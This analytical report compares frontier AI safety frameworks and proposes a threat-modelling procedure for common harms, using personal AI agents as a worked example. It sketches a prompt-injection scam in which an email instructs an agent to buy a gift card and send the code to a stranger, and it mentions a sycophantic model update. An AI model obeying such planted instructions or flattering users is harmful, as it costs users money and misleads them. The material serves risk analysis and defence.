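OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how it complies with Californian and European law. The table compares both with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the EU's code of practice, whose rules on severe risks are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

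| Framework | Harms tracked formally | Where sexual imagery belongs | Where emotional reliance belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that speeds up AI research | Separate content tests | Separate safety test since October 2025 |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | As above | As above |
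| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI with unintended goals; automated research | Usage Policy | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and AI with unintended goals | Google's other responsibility practices | Google's other responsibility practices |
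| EU code | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | An example to consider when listing possible risks | Could come under public mental health, another example |

The EU code defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Google DeepMind defines it as the misuse of a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). Neither definition covers people who become attached to a chatbot, though the term may sound as if it does. A lonely student who talks to a chatbot every evening is left out because nobody is targeting him.

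OpenAI's criteria for formally tracking a danger under its Preparedness Framework help explain why these harms are missing. The company must see a plausible route to harm and be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

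Fake nudes arguably meet every criterion except severity. Emotional reliance probably fails both severity and the last criterion, since it builds over months and people can recover from it. The Frontier Governance Framework sets a lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but these must come from a single incident, so 60 separate suicides would not meet it.

OpenAI set a high bar for its list so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic notes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important. A short list makes sense for a document that can stop a release, but the other harms need something comparable. A usage policy isn't enough, because it restricts what users may do but doesn't commit the company to holding back a model that fails a test.

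The drafters of the EU code faced the same choice. In CDT's open letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation and other groups objected that the third draft made it optional to assess the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Supporters of the draft had pointed to existing company frameworks, but the groups replied that only one of these set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child abuse material.

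The final code partly met their objection. When developers identify possible risks, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes both kinds of imagery. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Nudification sites can use older open models, so a developer could conclude that its new model adds nothing to the risk. The drafters also assumed these rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Hoffmann concluded from recorded incidents that a model's capabilities have so far been only weakly related to the risk of harm, so rules based on capability will miss much of the harm.

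### What companies changed after harm appeared

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political uses and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were split over the new version. Removing persuasion looks defensible, because covert persuasion seems to have achieved little in elections. But OpenAI did not start tracking flattery or attachment instead, and ten days after the change it finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

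After withdrawing that update, OpenAI said in May 2025 that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). On 27 October it announced that it was adding emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models. OpenAI had itself warned of early signs of attachment in August 2024, about 14 months earlier. Tests designed for users under 18 first appeared in OpenAI's safety report of 6 August, *GPT-5.6* (2026).

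OpenAI reported that the October model also improved on other difficult test conversations. The share of acceptable answers rose from 27 to 93 percent for mental health, from 79 to 91 percent for sexually exploitative content, and from 91 to 96 percent for sexual content involving minors. The emotional reliance test checks whether a reply breaks OpenAI's rules on unhealthy dependence. It can't show whether users become dependent, which would require following them over time.

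The companies can revise their frameworks quickly. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind added a lower tier in April 2026 to catch less extreme risks sooner, though so far it covers only weapons, automated AI research and AI with unintended goals. They could revise their plans for common harms as often.

### A revised procedure

A threat model for common harms could follow six steps:

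1. List what people might want from the system before listing what it can do. Include loneliness, jealousy and spite as well as money and power.
2. For each motive, estimate what it would cost a beginner, a hobbyist and a professional to act on it.
3. Imagine a satisfied user who breaks no rules, and describe his life after a year. Then work out which of his habits earn the company money.
4. List the people who could be hurt although they are neither customers nor investors.
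5. For each harm, name an early sign and the person or organization that would see it first.
6. Set a date for revising the model, and a threshold that would force an earlier revision.

The order matters because a capability such as producing realistic faces can serve many purposes, while a motive such as wanting a sexual image of a classmate shows who the offender and victim would be and where adults might first hear of it. The second step also helps analysts avoid the mistake OpenAI's team made with GPT-2, which was to picture only attackers like themselves. This step should compare how easy misuse is now with how easy it was several years earlier, and with how easy rival products make it, because many small marginal risks can add up.

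The steps come from the same cases that suggested the five factors, so the steps need testing on new products before anyone can say how well they work.

### Finding motives and victims

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020), by Karen Levy and Bruce Schneier, explains how partners, relatives and carers differ from the attacker security specialists often assume, a stranger who has to break in. Such a person may live with the victim, know the answers to her security questions and have access to her phone. He may have set up her accounts, or be able to make her hand over a password. His motive may be jealousy or sincere worry, so making the attack unprofitable won't necessarily stop him. Levy and Schneier advise designers not to treat a household as a single user with shared interests, and to expect relationships to change.

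Developers can also ask the people at risk what threatens them and what would help. Julia Slupska and colleagues call this participatory threat modelling, and they use it with people whom security research tends to overlook. In a 2022 study, Slupska and colleagues held five workshops with 32 migrant domestic workers in Britain. The workers named government surveillance first, then scams and harassment, and then monitoring by employers. Earlier research had tended to treat domestic workers as bystanders, or even as threats to the household. A sample of 32 is too small to show how common a threat is, and participants may not foresee what a new product will make possible. But a similar workshop with school counsellors could have alerted developers to fake nudes of pupils.

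A third method is to test how someone could use a product to hurt another person without hacking it. Ashkan Soltani, a former chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, called for such "abusability testing" in 2019. Apple's AirTag, a small tracking device for keys and bags, shows what a test might find. When Apple launched it in 2021, a tag hidden in someone's bag would make a sound only after three days away from its owner. If a man lived with the woman he was tracking, the tag would be near him every night and might never make a sound. A tester could have found this by asking two flatmates to try it. Apple later shortened the delay to between 8 and 24 hours.

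### Watching what happens after release

In a staged release, a company gives a product to a few people first and looks for problems before offering it more widely. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019 and looked for misuse between releases. Staged release works best for harms that appear quickly. If users take six months to become attached to a chatbot, a two-week trial will miss it. A company also can't take back an open model once it has published it.

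After release, a company can study real use without having staff read private conversations. In 2024 Anthropic described a system for this called Clio, in which a language model summarizes each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see a description of a group only if it includes enough different users. Anthropic used this method for a 2025 report, which found that about 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude involved emotional needs, such as advice on relationships, and that fewer than 0.5 percent involved companionship or role-play. A company can use such figures to spot a growing habit, but not to learn how it affects people's lives.

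Reports from outside can fill some of that gap. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework lists support tickets, regulators and the press among the ways the company may learn of an incident. But the law requires companies to report few common harms. Mengesha and colleagues point out that California's rules, and New York's from 2027, cover only catastrophes, security breaches and loss of control.

Mengesha and colleagues also propose a standard form for the questions a monitor should ask. Each question specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For software that shops on a user's behalf, a monitor might ask what share of the software's purchases US users dispute each quarter. If disputes rise from 1,000 to 3,000 while purchases rise from 10 million to 60 million, the rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Mengesha and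 colleagues would call this trend "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring, although disputes have tripled.

### An example: personal agents

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers who pay $20 a month, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things without being asked, through any accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada by October, according to Mark Zuckerberg. Because such agents are new, people who write threat models for them now can still learn from what those models get wrong.

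The first two steps might produce a table like this one. The costs are rough guesses.

| Who | What he wants | Skill needed | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jealous partner who knows the phone's passcode | To see whom the user writes to and what she buys | None | A few minutes |
| An online seller | To have agents choose his product | Editing a product page | A few dollars |
| A scammer | To have agents send him money or gift cards | Writing instructions that an agent will obey | $100 for a million emails |
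| A criminal gang or hostile government | To control many agents at once | Finding a serious flaw | Perhaps millions of dollars |

The scammer would use prompt injection, hiding instructions in text that an AI system will read. An email might tell the agent to buy a $50 gift card and send the code to a stranger. If a million emails cost $100 to send, he breaks even when one agent in 500,000 obeys. Safeguards that stop 99.99 percent of attempts would still let 100 through, earning him $5,000. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 500,000 attempts succeed, a developer would need to send about 1.5 million test emails without one succeeding. Even then, the scammer's emails might be more effective than the ones tested.

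A woman's partner can open the AI agent on her phone and ask it what she has been doing. A safeguard that looks for suspicious logins won't detect this, because he is using her phone and the correct passcode.

As an example of the third step, a man might let his agent order his groceries, book his trips and answer his sister's messages, and be delighted with it. After a year, he would be spending more because buying takes no effort, and he and his sister would have hardly spoken. He would keep his subscription partly because moving these routines to a rival would be tedious. If the company also took a 2 percent commission on purchases, $500 of monthly spending would earn it $10 on top of the $20 fee, and staff would have a reason to make the agent buy more readily.

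The sister belongs in the fourth step, since she never agreed to have a company's software read and answer her messages. So does a restaurant owner who takes bookings from agents that reserve tables at several places in case their users change their minds. These outsiders have no account through which to complain, and perhaps nobody counts them.

### A forecast for personal agents

The forecast below, made in December 2026, ranks five harms by how many people they are likely to affect by the end of 2027. The probabilities are judgements rather than calculations.

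| Rank | Harm | Early sign | Event to check on 31 December 2027 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agents swamp businesses and public offices with messages and bookings | More bookings that nobody keeps | A trade body or government office has published a count of the problem | 75% |
| 2 | Agents buy things that users did not want | More refund requests per 10,000 purchases | A consumer regulator has taken formal action over such purchases | 60% |
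| 3 | Scammers get agents to send them money | Banks see agents paying newly opened accounts | A bank or police force has reported at least 1,000 victims | 55% |
| 4 | Partners or relatives use agents to watch or control someone | Calls to abuse helplines mention agents | A charity has documented at least 50 cases | 50% |
| 5 | An attacker takes over a very large number of agents | Many agents take the same unexpected action within an hour | An agent's developer has confirmed an attack on at least 100,000 agents | 10% |

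The fifth harm comes last because it probably won't happen by then, but it could do more damage than the other four combined. The fourth may affect fewer people than the third but harm each of them more. A developer should revise the ranking by 1 June 2027, or sooner if users dispute more than one in 5,000 agent purchases in any month.

Forecasts with probabilities and a deadline can be scored. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

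**Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²**

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Suppose the first, third and fourth events happen and the other two don't. The squared errors are 0.0625, 0.36, 0.2025, 0.25 and 0.01, which average to a score of 0.177. If a regulator also acts over unwanted purchases, the score improves to 0.137. Because one event can change the score that much, five forecasts are far too few to separate skill from luck. A company would need to keep scoring its forecasts for years across many products.

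The score is also a poor check on forecasts of rare disasters. If no attacker takes over 100,000 agents, a forecaster who said 10 percent has a squared error of 0.01, and one who said 1 percent has 0.0001. Averaged over the five forecasts, the difference is only about 0.002, although the first forecaster thought the attack ten times as likely.

### Privacy, long lists and late lessons

Watching for early signs can itself harm people. To find out whether users are becoming attached to a chatbot, a company has to process some of the most private things they write. OpenAI has tested "safety summaries" that help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. The tests have so far covered self-harm and harm to others. The summaries may help someone in a crisis, but they involve recording sensitive facts that the person may not want a company to hold.

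Grouping conversations reduces the intrusion but hides rare harms. If analysts see only groups of at least 1,000 users, a problem that affects 300 people never appears. For many harms, there is better evidence outside the conversations, such as refund requests, calls to helplines and anonymous surveys of volunteers, which can reveal a problem without anyone reading a user's messages. A company should try these sources first and analyse conversations only for harms that leave no other trace.

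A second worry is that long lists dilute effort, but a harm can stay on the list without getting an equal share of the work. If a team of 20 people divided its 100 working days a week evenly among 100 harms, each would get one day, which is too little to build a good test. The team could instead work on ten harms at a time and check one early sign for each of the other 90 every three months. It should drop an entry if nobody can name a sign that would show the harm was growing.

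The objection about catastrophes is harder to answer. People can learn from early incidents how to prevent later ones, but this approach fails if the first incident kills a million people. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework acknowledges that some safeguards may be needed before a harm has ever happened.

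Early signs of catastrophes have to come from tests of what models can do and from near misses, which the EU code defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The code also requires developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have reached. These estimates can be checked for accuracy long before any disaster. If a company repeatedly expects to reach a tier in two years and reaches it in six months, its safeguards will probably be late too.

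### Separate budgets

Common harms and tail risks compete for the same staff and money, and a single ranking treats one or the other badly. If a company ranks harms by expected yearly cost, a possible catastrophe could rank above or below a common fraud, depending on whose estimate of its probability the company believes. If it ranks them by number of incidents, a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet will rank last.

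Separate budgets would keep common harms and catastrophes from competing for the same money. A company could decide once a year how to divide its safety spending between the two, and then rank harms only within each part. It could judge the work on common harms by results, such as fewer victims in a survey. It would have to judge the work on catastrophes by tests and near misses, because most years will have no catastrophe even if the work is poor.

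A fixed split of the budget between common harms and tail risks can waste money. If another $1 million would prevent 10,000 frauds but hardly change the risk of a catastrophe, it should go to preventing fraud. Some work, such as securing a company's computers, also helps with both. Letting managers move up to a tenth of the money during the year would allow for this without letting them shift everything in response to one bad headline or frightening estimate. The safety frameworks already give tail risks something like a protected budget. Common harms need one too, with a named person who can delay a release.

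### Building resilience

Any list of threats will leave something out. Resilience is the ability of people and institutions to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will determine how quickly it has effects.

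Resilience is useful because it doesn't depend on a correct forecast. A bank that delays large first payments to new accounts by a day can stop a scam whether the customer was fooled by a cloned voice or a deepfaked video call, or the customer's AI agent obeyed a planted instruction. A platform that quickly removes intimate images helps the victim whichever app produced them. A hospital that can work on paper for a week is safer from any cyberattack, whether or not the attackers use AI.

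Resilience measures often burden people who did not create the risk. If a bank delays every payment to catch fraud, and one in 1,000 is fraudulent, it holds up 999 legitimate payments for each fraudulent one. Schools and hospitals would have to pay for training and backup systems while AI developers earned the profits, unless taxes or liability rules shifted some of the cost to the developers. Resilience also helps less with irreversible harms, though stocks of vaccines and protective equipment could limit deaths from a biological attack.

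A further difficulty is that if organizations change slowly, as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan assume, they will also be slow to build resilience, while attackers can adopt a new model within days of its release. A bank can introduce a payment delay within months, but training a country's teachers and police to deal with image-based abuse takes years, so that work has to start well before anyone knows which tools abusers will use.
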